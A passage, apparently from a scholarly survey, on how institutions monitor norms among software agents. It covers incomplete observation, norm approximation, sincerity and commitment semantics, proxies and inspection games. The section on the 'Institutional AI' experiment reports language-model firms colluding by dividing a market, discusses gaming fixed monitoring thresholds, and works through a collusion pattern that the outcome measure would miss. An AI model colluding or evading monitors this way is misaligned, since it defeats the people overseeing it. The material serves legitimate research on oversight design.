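It may be unfair to blame r2 for its violation. Both of its exits led to occupied offices, and the example doesn't allow robots to wait, so it had no way to comply. Criado and Such recognise that cases like this may be a sign of a badly designed norm, though an agent may also have got itself into the situation. r3 is easier to blame, because it could have gone to f, which was empty.

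If robots could wait, the monitor could not conclude that r2 had violated the norm, because r2 might have stayed in d. Reconstruction is sound only if the monitor has a correct list of what agents can do and when. Criado and Such also assume that every action has a fixed, known effect and that nothing except the agents' actions changes the situation. These assumptions are reasonable for robots in a corridor, but a donor's condition can change without anyone acting, which makes the hospital's account of it outdated.

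The simulated robots choose their moves at random and do not try to avoid the cameras, which is perhaps the most important limitation for an institution with self-interested participants. If r3 had left office a through an unwatched corridor, as r2 did, the monitor could not have ruled out that r3 went from e to f, and so could not have concluded that r3 had violated the norm. An agent that knows where the cameras are can choose its movements to create this kind of doubt, so the percentages in the table are likely to be too high for agents trying not to be caught.

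The same kind of inference can still help with the heart deadline. Suppose a courier employed by the institution collects the heart from the hospital at 13:10. The surgeons must have extracted it by then, whatever time the hospital reports. If the allocator has not assigned it by 19:10, the institution can be certain that the allocator has missed the deadline. If the allocator assigns it at 18:30, the institution cannot tell whether the deadline was met, because the courier's evidence shows only that the extraction was no later than 13:10.

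### Adding monitors

One way to deal with an incomplete record is to observe more. Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by keeping only the histories consistent with what every monitor observed. This can help even if each monitor is useless alone. Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that exactly one of two surgeons must be on call, and that one monitor observes the first surgeon's status and another observes the second's. Neither monitor alone can ever show whether the norm was violated, because that also depends on the other surgeon, but the two together can settle every case.

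For this to work, the monitors have to share their observations. If they shared only their verdicts, both would always report "unknown". A summary can also lose too much information. If the institution learned only whether both surgeons were on call, it would detect a violation when they both were, but when they weren't, it could not tell whether one was on call or neither was.

Determining in advance whether a set of monitors is sufficient can be hard. Bulling and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms may take time exponential in the size of the system's description. This is no harder than the standard problem of checking a system's design against a rule in the same logic. But the designer also needs a model of everything that could happen, including everything that agents built by others might do.

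*A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification*, a later paper by Testerink, Bulling and Dastani, describes networks of local monitors, each with a limited view, that exchange information to check a rule together. Such networks depend on reliable communication and honest participants. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) explicitly assumes that no monitor is malicious, that messages may arrive out of order but are never lost, and that all components share a clock.

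An institution that owns all the cameras can probably rely on these assumptions, but honesty is in question if the extra monitor is a hospital's laboratory or if the institution pays agents to monitor each other. A single monitor that wrongly excludes the true history can make the combined verdict wrong. Sometimes the monitors together rule out every candidate history, and then the institution knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

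### Changing the norm

Alternatively, the institution can keep its monitor and change the norm, as Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) propose in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*. In their example, cars may not exceed 60 mph on a stretch of ring road, and for simplicity the only possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80. The speed camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it detects a violation at 80 but can't distinguish a car at 70, which is speeding, from one at 60. Under the paper's method, the institution would replace the limit of 60 with a limit of 70, which the camera can check perfectly.

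The method replaces the norm's condition, its deadline, and whatever it requires or forbids with tests the monitor can carry out. Each test can be narrower than the original, so that it is true only when the original is true, or broader, so that it is true whenever the original is true and perhaps in other cases. To avoid false accusations, the institution should choose between them as follows.

| Part of the norm | In an obligation | In a prohibition |
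|---|---|---|
| Condition | Narrower, so it applies in fewer cases | Narrower, so it applies in fewer cases |
| What the norm requires or forbids | Broader, so it is easier to fulfil | Narrower, so it forbids less |
| Deadline | Narrower, so the agent has at least as much time | Broader, so the ban ends no later |

An institution can replace a norm that its monitor cannot check perfectly with one that it can, chosen so that anyone who violates the new norm has also violated the original. Alechina and colleagues prove that if each replacement is as close to the original as the available tests allow, no other perfectly checkable norm would let the monitor catch more violations without making false accusations. They also show that finding these replacements can take exponential time and that this is probably unavoidable.

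With the courier's evidence, the institution could require the allocator to assign a heart within six hours of collection. This norm is fair to the allocator, because no allocator that met the original deadline would violate it. But it protects the patient less than the original did, because it would allow the assignment at 18:30 even if the heart had by then been out of the donor's body for six and a half hours.

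An institution that is more concerned about missed violations could make the norm stricter instead. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original, but it may prohibit behaviour that the original allows. For example, if surgeons extract hearts only after the hospital has offered them, the institution could count the six hours from when it receives the offer. It would then catch every late assignment, but it would also sanction some allocators that had met the original deadline. It would still have to trust hospitals not to extract hearts before offering them.

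The institution doesn't have to choose between these two norms if it records both times. Suppose it receives the offer at 11:30 and the courier collects the heart at 13:10. An allocator that assigns the heart by 17:30 has certainly complied, and one that hasn't assigned it by 19:10 has certainly violated the norm. The institution needs to ask someone who was in the operating theatre only if the assignment falls between those times, for example at 18:30.

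For an obligation without a deadline, the only useful option is a stricter norm, such as one that adds a deadline. The agent could always comply later, so a norm that ruled out false accusations would rule out all accusations. With a deadline, however, the institution will sometimes sanction an agent that would have complied eventually.

Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide whether to comply. But drivers who know that the camera detects only speeds above 70 can drive at 70 without being caught. The method keeps the set of undetectable violations as small as possible but does not account for how often each one occurs, and drivers may well commit the undetectable ones more often in response to the new limit.

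## Norms about belief and intention, and observable substitutes for them

No instrument measures whether an agent believes what it reports, or whether two agents have decided to act together, whereas even a speed camera that cannot tell 60 mph from 70 measures speed. Institutions still have norms about both belief and joint intention, and an early standard for communication between software agents shows what goes wrong when designers write such a norm down literally.

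### The sincerity condition

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wanted agents from different companies to understand each other's messages, so it published a library of standard message types, such as "inform" and "request", with formal definitions (FIPA, 2002). The definition of "inform" allows an agent to tell another agent something only if the sender believes it is true. This requirement is called the sincerity condition.

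Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, give the full precondition for agent i to inform agent j of A:

`Bel_i A AND NOT Bel_i (BelIf_j A OR Uif_j A)`

The part before the first AND is the sincerity condition, which requires that i believes A. The rest requires that i does not think j already has an opinion about A, where having an opinion means believing A, believing its opposite, or considering one of the two probable. Oddly, a buyer who ends a negotiation by repeating the agreed price breaks the rule, because the buyer believes the seller already knows it.

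The sincerity condition is meant to let the receiver draw conclusions. FIPA states this for a related message, "confirm", which an agent sends when it thinks the receiver is unsure whether the content is true. The receiver is entitled to believe that the sender believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver also believes the content depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

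In the organ example, the institution would be entitled to conclude from "inform: the donor's blood group is A" that the hospital believes the blood group is A. But this entitlement is useful only if hospitals comply with the sincerity condition, and someone would have to be able to find out whether they do.

### Testing for belief

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) describes a tester who is given a program and the definition of a communication language, and must determine whether the program respects the definition whenever it sends a message. Checking the format of the messages is trivial. To check their meaning, the tester would treat the sincerity condition as a specification and try to prove that the program never sends "inform A" without believing A.

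Computer scientists have methods for proving that a program meets a specification. But as Wooldridge pointed out in 1998, nobody knows how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs and intentions to a program. To prove that a program believes A before it sends a message, a tester must first know what it means for the program to believe A.

Suppose the tester says that an agent believes it is raining if its memory contains a list labelled "beliefs" with the entry "raining". Most programs have no such list, so under this criterion they could never inform anyone of anything. A programmer could also add the list to satisfy the tester without letting it influence what the agent does. But if the tester gives up the criterion, the tester has no basis for choosing between claims about the agent's beliefs, and the agent counts as compliant whenever its designer says it is.

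Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argues that current theories of belief and intention do not let anyone uniquely determine an agent's beliefs, even from the full details of its construction. If he is right, an institution that inspected every agent's source code would still be unable to apply the sincerity condition. Singh also objects that communication is public while beliefs are private, so defining it in terms of beliefs leaves out what the parties have done to each other by exchanging messages.

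If a deal between two companies' agents collapses, the companies need to find out which agent broke the standard. They can't do that if the standard can only be checked against the agents' internal states, and an agent that ignores the standard is then treated the same as one that follows it.

Wooldridge tried to save the test by replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that has an exact meaning for programs. A program's state consists of its current position in the code and the values of its variables. The program knows A if A is true in every situation in which the program would be in that state. Bulling and colleagues' monitors apply this same test to histories.

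One of Wooldridge's examples is an eight-line program that sets a variable x to 5 and promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It then adds 1 to x until x exceeds 6, and makes the announcement. A program always knows the values of its own variables, so it knows that the announcement is true when it makes it. Wooldridge outlines how to prove, from the code alone, that every message the program sends satisfies his definition.

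The method works for claims about x, but the hospital's reports are about the world. Suppose the hospital's program stores the laboratory's result in a variable. The program would be in the same state if the laboratory had mixed up two samples and returned the same result for the wrong donor. So unless the tester assumes that laboratories never make mistakes, the program never knows the donor's blood group in Wooldridge's sense, and it is not allowed to inform anyone of it. It is allowed to report only what the laboratory said. Requiring the program to report the laboratory's result accurately could be a better norm for the institution, since an auditor with access to the laboratory's records could check the program's report against them.

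Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later applied model checking to agents written in a variant of a language called MABLE. Model checking automatically verifies whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification. MABLE programs have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so the checker can find them in the code. A company can use this method to test its own agents, but an institution can't require it of external agents without dictating how their owners build them, and it would still need the code. A language model can write out its reasoning in plain words, but the institution has to decide whether to trust that text, as it does with any other report.

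### Social commitments

Singh proposes to define messages by what they commit the sender to. In an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid, and pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge whatever the customer was thinking. The bid and the authorisation are institutional facts, which anyone who saw the act and knows the rules can establish. Singh treats "inform" the same way. An agent that sends the message takes on commitments regardless of what it believes.

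In a social commitment, a debtor commits to a creditor within a context, which is the group or institution where the commitment holds. Singh borrows from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that every communication involves three claims: that it is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. He turns each claim into a commitment, so a hospital that reports a blood group takes on three commitments.

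| Claim | What the hospital is committed to | How the institution might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The donor's blood group is A | Have a laboratory test another sample |
| Sincerity | The hospital believes that the blood group is A | Look for conflicts with its other messages and actions |
| Justification | The hospital has reason to know the blood group | Ask for evidence that it tested the donor |

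Other messages create different commitments. An agent that makes a promise is committed to carrying it out, intending to carry it out, and being able to do so. An agent that gives a permission is committed to having the authority to give it.

Agents can also change or cancel commitments, within limits set by what Singh calls metacommitments, or commitments about other commitments. A debtor can break any commitment, but a metacommitment may determine what the debtor then owes instead. Gaudou and colleagues note that commitment-based approaches typically treat a request as creating a conditional commitment, which becomes unconditional when the other agent responds positively. An offer can work the same way. For example, a seller in the water market might offer the use of a water right for a month, on condition that the buyer accepts within an hour.

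| What happens | The seller's commitment to transfer the right |
|---|---|
| The seller makes the offer | Exists, but depends on the buyer accepting |
| The hour passes without an acceptance | Lapses |
| The buyer accepts in time | Becomes unconditional |
| The seller registers the transfer by the agreed date | Ends, fulfilled |
| The seller withdraws under a rule that allows this for a fee | Ends, and the seller now owes the fee |
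| The agreed date passes with no transfer and no withdrawal | Broken |

Someone who can see the messages, the register and a clock can follow every step. Singh points out that an observer, including another participant, can keep a record of the commitments and use it to work out who has complied. AMELI's lists of pending obligations are similar, but an obligation in AMELI is always to send a particular message, while a commitment can be to the truth of any statement.

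Commitments also let agents skip steps. If the rules already commit a seller to honouring every bid above a certain price, the seller does not have to accept such a bid separately. A protocol defined as a fixed graph of messages would still require the acceptance.

The substitute norm concerns a claim about the world, such as "the blood group is A", which somebody with a sample can test, perhaps long after the surgeons have transplanted the organ. But it doesn't make a donor's blood group any easier to check, and the institution can no longer distinguish a mistake from a lie.

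| | The blood group is as reported | The blood group is different |
|---|---|---|
| **The hospital believes its report** | No commitment broken | Honest mistake: only the commitment to truth is broken |
| **The hospital does not believe its report** | A lie that happens to be true: only the commitment to sincerity is broken | A lie: both are broken |

A second blood test can show the institution whether a report was true, but not whether the agent who made it believed it. Singh keeps the commitment to sincerity in his definitions but concedes that agents in open environments cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere. They can sometimes catch an insincere agent contradicting itself. Otherwise they would need strong assumptions about how the agent works, which commitments were supposed to make unnecessary.

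An institution that sanctions false reports regardless of belief treats careless and dishonest hospitals alike. This has some merit, because hospitals are in the best position to prevent mix-ups, and a hospital that is sanctioned for every false report has a reason to test twice. But the same rule gives a hospital that discovers its own mistake a reason to keep quiet, and it never catches a hospital that reports something it believes is false but that happens to be true. A lighter sanction for mistakes that hospitals report themselves would reduce the incentive to keep quiet, though a hospital that had lied and expected to be found out could then claim to have made a mistake.

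### Treating only expressed beliefs as public

According to *Logical formalization of social commitments*, the commitment approach has two drawbacks: commitment has no clear, unambiguous definition, and commitments have no connection to the agents' reasoning. The second matters to anyone building an agent, because a list of commitments does not explain how the agent decides what to say.

Gaudou and colleagues keep the link to belief by changing what the institution records. When an agent informs a group of A, it publicly expresses a belief in A, and this expression is there for everyone to observe even if the agent believes nothing of the kind. They write the result as

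`G_K G_i A`

where K is the group following the conversation. G_K means "it is grounded for K that", or roughly that K treats it as publicly established, and G_i means "agent i believes that". Members of the group may privately think that the agent is lying, but they can't deny that it has committed itself.

The idea explains what is wrong with saying "it is raining and I do not believe that it is raining". Both halves could be true, but the speaker expresses a belief that it is raining by asserting the first half, then denies having that belief in the second.

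Gaudou and colleagues also replace FIPA's private preconditions with public ones. Before a sender tells a group that A is true, it must not already have expressed a belief in A to that group. The addressees must not have expressed a belief in A or said that they don't believe it. The sender also must not have said that it doesn't believe A. This last condition replaces sincerity and requires only that the sender be consistent in public. An institution that has all the messages can check all these conditions without knowing anything about the agents' programs.

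Consistency is a much weaker requirement than sincerity. If a hospital reports blood group A at noon and says at one o'clock that it does not believe the group is A, the institution can see the conflict without testing any blood. But a hospital that reports the same false blood group every time complies. The requirement can also obstruct honest agents, because a hospital that discovers a mix-up needs to contradict its earlier report. An institution that requires consistency would therefore have to let agents withdraw earlier reports. Gaudou and colleagues leave belief revision to later work.

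Their logic also allows an agent to express opposite beliefs to different audiences, because it keeps a separate account of what is grounded for each group. In one example, agent 0 believes that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 in private that agent 2 is not. When agent 2 joins the conversation, agent 0 tells them both that agent 2 is smart. An institution can notice the conflict only if it has a record of both conversations, which it may not have for a hospital and its insurer, because they talk outside the institution's platform.

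Gaudou and colleagues use the same notation to define asserting A as making it public that one believes A, and conceding A as making it public that one does not believe the opposite. A hospital that has tested the donor can assert the blood group, while one that has only seen another hospital's paperwork might just concede it. An institution could reasonably record the two differently.

Grounding does not establish what anyone ought to do. If one agent asks another to pass the salt, it becomes grounded that the first agent wants the salt. Gaudou and colleagues deliberately do not say whether the other agent has to pass it, so the institution still needs norms to settle that.

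### Proxies and false alarms

Agents who collude or show favouritism usually send no message that the institution can hold them to. Two auctioneers who fix prices usually haven't promised not to, and any such promise would be no easier to check than the original norm. The institution then needs a proxy, an observable condition that it checks instead of the one it can't observe.

Alechina and colleagues' replacement speed limit was also an observable substitute, but it could never cause a false accusation, because every car above 70 is also above 60. Closing at the same price has no such logical connection to colluding. Innocent auctioneers may do it too, and some who collude deliberately close at different prices. A monitor that relies on the closing price is therefore neither sound nor complete, and the institution has to ask how often it will be wrong.

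Suppose that 2 per cent of agents collude, that the proxy raises an alarm for 90 per cent of those who do, and that it also raises one for 5 per cent of those who don't. These are invented figures, but they are generous to the proxy. Among 10,000 agents:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colluding** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Not colluding** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

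Only 180 of the 670 alarms are correct, or about 27 per cent. An institution that sanctioned every flagged agent would punish almost three innocent agents for each guilty one. The proxy raises a false alarm for only one innocent agent in twenty, but innocent agents outnumber guilty ones 49 to 1.

The alarm is still very informative. It raises the probability that an agent is colluding from 2 to 27 per cent, and an agent without an alarm has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being a colluder. If the institution investigated only the agents with alarms, it would find 180 of the 200 colluders by examining 670 agents instead of 10,000. An alarm is therefore a much better reason to open an investigation than to impose a fine.

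For nine out of ten alarms to be correct while still catching 90 per cent of colluders, the institution would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. A second proxy might help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 87 per cent of agents that set off both alarms would be colluding, and requiring both alarms would catch 81 per cent of colluders. But it is often unrealistic to assume independence. Two auctioneers who sell to the same buyers may close at the same price, at the same time and on the same days without colluding, so proxies based on price, time and day could all wrongly flag them.

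The share of correct alarms also depends on how common collusion is. If 10 per cent of agents colluded, two-thirds of the original proxy's alarms would be correct. The institution usually doesn't know what percentage of agents collude, because collusion is hard to observe, which is why it needed a proxy. It could estimate the percentage by investigating a random sample of all agents, whether or not they triggered an alarm, provided that a thorough investigation can determine whether an agent colluded.

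### When agents respond to the proxy

These calculations treat the error rates as fixed, but agents who know what the institution measures may change them. Auctioneers who collude can arrange to close a few cents apart. If this lowered the proxy's detection rate from 90 to 30 per cent and left the false alarm rate unchanged, only 11 per cent of alarms would be correct. Some honest auctioneers might also avoid closing at the same price as a competitor, even when it was the best price available, which would reduce false alarms at the expense of their customers.

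Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a more general version of the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Rewarding a measured task makes the worker put more effort into it, and if the tasks compete for the worker's time or attention, some of that effort is taken from the unmeasured tasks. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

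With one measured and one unmeasured task, and a worker who would do some of both without a bonus, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

`B1 - k × B2`

B1 is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B2 is the same for the unmeasured task. The factor k is how much unmeasured effort is lost for each unit of measured effort gained. The size of the reward also depends on how noisy the measurement is and how much the worker dislikes risk, but these don't affect whether the reward should be positive.

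Suppose an institution can measure how promptly a hospital files its reports but not how carefully it tests the blood. An extra hour spent on promptness is worth 3 to the institution but takes half an hour from testing, and an hour of testing is worth 8. The formula gives 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, so a bonus for promptness would do harm, even though promptness is useful. Fines for late reports would have the same effect. If testing and reporting did not compete for the same staff, k would be zero and the institution could reward promptness without reducing testing.

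Adding a requirement that the institution can measure can therefore reduce compliance with one that it can't. Requiring the allocator to write a medical justification for each choice gives it a reason to write good justifications. Whether its choices become fairer depends on whether unfair choices are harder to justify convincingly, and the allocator may be equally good at justifying fair and unfair ones.

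### A market experiment with sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a proxy for collusion on AI agents that could respond to it. They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose quantities of two products. The firms saw up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits, and kept notes for themselves, but couldn't message each other. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), which this one partly replicates, such firms learned to divide the market, each concentrating on the product it could make more cheaply and leaving the other to its competitor.

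Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules about competition. In the second, every prompt contained a notice that prohibited collusion, restricting output, and specialising in some products while leaving others to a competitor, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms' decisions. In the third, software monitored the market and could issue warnings, fines and temporary suspensions, and each firm received a notice every round about its own status and the other firm's.

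The norm in the third regime obliges a firm to "choose quantities independently". This is a norm about reasoning, and the monitoring software never looks at the firms' reasoning. It applies fixed thresholds to four signals:

- the firms change their quantities in the same direction at the same time;
- their quantities of a product remain similar for several rounds;
- one firm has a large share of the market for a product;
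- a firm makes much more of one product than of the other.

The outcome measure is also indirect. It combines market concentration with specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms share a market equally and 1 if one has it all. Specialisation is 0 if a firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare both figures with what would happen if each firm chose its best response to the other, and sort each run into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

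They ran each regime 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference. With two Grok-4 Fast firms the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two GPT-5 Mini firms it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Monitoring and sanctions lowered the average tier for all six pairings. A test that treats each pairing as one observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs, so it mainly reflects that all six moved in the same direction.

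The institution had to intervene often to get this result. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and at least one firm received a warning or sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. The fines started at 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 100 per cent, so the experiment provides little evidence about milder sanctions.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement was a reduction in collusion. Concentration and specialisation appear in both the signals that trigger fines and the outcome measure. Firms under review received notices to "diversify across commodities", which directly lowers the specialisation score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose sanction settings that had reduced severe market division in screening, although they then fixed those settings and collected new runs for the comparison. The results show convincingly that firms will stop doing what the institution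 measures and fines, which a written ban on the same behaviour failed to achieve.

But firms can collude without specialising. Under the demand and costs that Lin and colleagues used, two competing firms would each make about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other, and both products would sell for about 63 dollars. If the firms divided the market, each would make 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price would rise to 70 dollars, which would count as severe collusion under the outcome measure.

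If each firm instead made 30 units of each product, the price would again be 70 dollars, so customers would be no better off than under the divided market. Each firm would earn 1,500 dollars a round, compared with about 1,444 from competing and 1,800 from dividing the market. Yet this would fall in tier 0 of the outcome measure, because the firms would be less specialised, and neither market more concentrated, than under competition.

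The signal for similar quantities might catch firms that did this, but the outcome measure would not. Total profit offers some independent evidence. It fell by 16 per cent under sanctions, as one would expect if the firms were competing more, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the fines. Prices and total output would be a better test, since neither directly triggers a sanction.

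Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their own framework, and they acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They also list the small market and the lack of communication between firms as limitations. A firm that independently decides to make only its cheaper product would look the same to the monitor as a colluding firm, and with two firms and no messages, it isn't obvious what else would distinguish them.

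The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common collusion is. Half the runs without rules ended in severe collusion, so false alarms were a small problem compared with the invented example, where only 2 per cent of agents colluded. If a proxy with that example's error rates monitored a market where half the firms colluded, about 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. If sanctions then reduced collusion to 5.6 per cent, only about half of its alarms would be right. An institution that deters most violations therefore has to be more careful about acting on the alarms that remain.

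## Checking only some of the time

Investigating an alarm costs money, even when the investigation is certain to settle the matter. Suppose a norm requires hospitals to test a donor's blood before reporting the blood group. An inspector who visits the laboratory can find out whether the test took place, but the institution can't afford a visit for every donor, so this predicate belongs to the grade that is too costly to check every time. The institution has to decide how often to check, and whether to choose cases at random, on a schedule, or because they look suspicious.

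### When a violation does not pay

Suppose a hospital gains g by skipping the test. The institution checks each report with probability p, and a check uncovers a violation with probability d, so the institution catches a violation with probability pd. A hospital that it catches forfeits g and pays a fine F. On average, a violation brings the hospital

`(1 − pd) × g − pd × F`

while compliance brings it nothing. The violation does not pay if this amount is negative, which is the case when

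`pd > g / (g + F)`

If g is 100 and F is 900, pd has to be above 0.1. The required rate of checking depends on how good the checks are.

| Fine F | Chance d that a check uncovers the violation | Share of reports the institution must check |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | More than 10% |
| 900 | 0.5 | More than 20% |
| 900 | 0.05 | Even checking all of them is not enough |
| 100 | 1 | More than 50% |
| 100 | 0.5 | Even checking all of them is not enough |
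| Any amount | 0 | Even checking all of them is not enough |

With a fine of 100 and checks that work half the time, a hospital that faces a check on every report gains 100 in half the cases and loses 100 in the other half. It breaks even, and at any lower rate of checking it makes a profit. (A hospital that dislikes risk might still comply.)

The kind of check can matter more than its frequency. Suppose a hospital skips the test and copies the blood group from the donor's old medical file, and such files are right in 19 cases out of 20. If the institution checks by testing the donor's blood again, it uncovers only one such violation in 20, and even retesting every donor would not deter a hospital that faces a fine of 900. An inspector who asks for the laboratory's records would notice the missing test almost every time, so inspecting slightly more than a tenth of cases would be enough to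 deter the hospital.

When d is zero, pd is also zero, so neither more frequent checks nor a higher fine will deter violations. This may be the case for favouritism, which need not show in the allocator's messages. More audits of those messages would then cost money without giving the allocator any reason to change. The institution would first have to find a proxy that raises d above zero.

Under this condition, an institution could also save money by combining rare checks with very large fines. With a fine of 99,900, checking one report in a thousand would be about enough. But an honest hospital would then face ruin if an inspector made a mistake, and the institution may have no way to collect the fine.

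Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, separate sanctions that a violator must carry out itself, such as paying a fine, from those that others may impose on it. Someone has to check that the violator pays, and in their model a violation becomes "irrecoverable" if the violator doesn't pay in time. The institution can then lower the agent's reputation, revoke its authorisations or expel it. An external agent can avoid all of these by leaving, so unless the institution holds a deposit, it cannot count on collecting more than staying is worth to the agent. For example, if staying is worth 100 to a hospital, a fine of 900 deters it no more than a fine of 100.

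### Why an inspector stops looking

So far the institution has fixed p in advance. Suppose instead that an inspector decides each day whether to check. If checks are frequent enough that every hospital complies, they find nothing, and the inspector will want to save the cost. Hospitals that expect this will start skipping tests, which gives the inspector a reason to check again. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces its solution to these circular preferences. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its behaviour alone, both choose at random.

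Suppose a visit costs the institution 20 and always uncovers a violation in time to prevent harm, while an undetected violation causes harm worth 400. The fine goes to someone else.

| | Hospital tests | Hospital skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | Institution −20, hospital 0 | Institution −20, hospital −900 |
| **Inspector stays away** | Institution 0, hospital 0 | Institution −400, hospital +100 |

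The inspector has to visit with a probability of 10 per cent, because at any other rate the hospital would clearly prefer either to run the test or to skip it, and the inspector would adjust the rate in response. The hospital has to skip the test with a probability of 5 per cent, because that is the only rate at which the average harm a visit prevents (5 per cent of 400) equals the cost of the visit. Raising the fine to 1,900 would halve the number of visits but leave violations at 5 per cent, because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits.

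The outcome is much better if the inspector can announce a strategy and be bound by it, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. An institution that commits to visiting in just over 10 per cent of cases gives hospitals a reason to comply every time. Its average cost per case falls from 20 to about 2. The hospital is no worse off, because it gained nothing on average from its violations in the original equilibrium.

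Hospitals have to believe that the institution will keep its commitment, even though it could save money by breaking it. von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect, with a probability that others can verify. An electronic institution might use software instead. Fornara and Colombetti's system includes a special agent that can only follow rules stated before the interaction starts. If that agent draws the cases for inspection, and the hospitals can check that the software works this way, an inspector can't quietly skip any of them.

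Von Stengel mainly studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, while the other side sees each inspection as it happens. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in ten days, and a hospital wants to skip one test, again with a gain of 100 and a fine of 900. In his solution, the inspector visits with probability 1/(n + 9) when n days remain, which is about 5 per cent on the first day and 9 per cent on the ninth, and always visits on the last day if the visit is still unused.

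The hospital can expect to gain about 47 from this arrangement, because there is a 47 per cent chance that the inspector will use the visit before the last day, and the hospital can then skip a test without risk. Even if the inspector commits to the probabilities in advance, the hospital complies only while the inspector has a visit left and violates the norm once the visit is gone.

If the institution instead used a separate draw each day to decide whether to visit, with a probability of just over 10 per cent, it would still average about one visit in ten days, but the hospital could not gain on any day. A visit on Monday would not change the chance of one on Tuesday. The institution would need a more flexible budget, because about 7 per cent of ten-day periods would include three or more visits.

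In von Stengel's solution, the inspector's probabilities of inspecting do not depend on how many violations have already gone undetected. This is useful to an institution with an incomplete record, because the inspector does not need to know that number. The result assumes that an inspection never misses a violation and that the game ends when the inspector catches one.

### Letting reports trigger the checks

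An institution can also use an agent's own report to decide whether to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed this for two parties who share a risk, such as an investor and a firm. Only the firm knows how much its project has earned, unless someone pays for an audit, which always reveals the true figure. Before the project starts, the parties agree on which earnings will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay in each case.

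If the firm's payment to the investor depended on an unaudited report, the firm would report whatever figure led to the smallest payment. Without an audit, the payment therefore has to be the same whatever the firm earned, for example 50. A firm that earned only 30 can ask for an audit, which might cost it 5, and then pay the investor 20. A firm that earned 80 can't get the same reduction by claiming it earned 30, because the audit would reveal its actual earnings.

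Townsend shows that, under his assumptions, the best contract of this kind requires an audit only when earnings fall below some level. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the borrower repays a fixed amount unless they go bankrupt. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where customers don't claim for small losses, so the insurer has nothing to verify.

The organ institution could treat excuses similarly. Suppose an allocator may exceed the six-hour limit if the transport breaks down. The institution would check transport records only when an allocator misses the deadline and claims a breakdown, and would spend nothing on records for other allocators.

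Townsend's contract works only if both parties are bound by it, as the model assumes. When it works, only firms with low earnings ask for audits, so an audit only confirms what the investor already believes. The firm and the investor could then agree to skip the audit and share the saving. But if firms expected this, those with high earnings would also claim to have earned little.

Townsend also shows that auditing every low report can be wasteful. In an example with two possible levels of earnings, auditing low reports with a probability somewhat below one still keeps the firm honest and costs less. He calls this a major criticism of his own fixed rule. If penalties could hurt the firm without limit, the probability of an audit could be close to zero. This is the same trade-off between fines and checks as in the deterrence condition.

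An institution can save a lot of work by using reports to choose cases and then checking a random sample of them. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 allocators claim a breakdown, and that a false claim gains the allocator 100 but carries a fine of 900. Checking one claim in eight takes 25 checks and is enough to deter false claims. Checking one in eight of all allocators takes 125 checks and deters false claims no better.

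### Paying agents to check each other

An institution can have its participants do the checking instead of employing inspectors. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a website whose users may not post abusive comments or copyrighted images. Checking a post takes some effort, but a user who finds a violation can prove it almost instantly. Users pay one token to post and earn tokens by finding bad posts, which the site discards.

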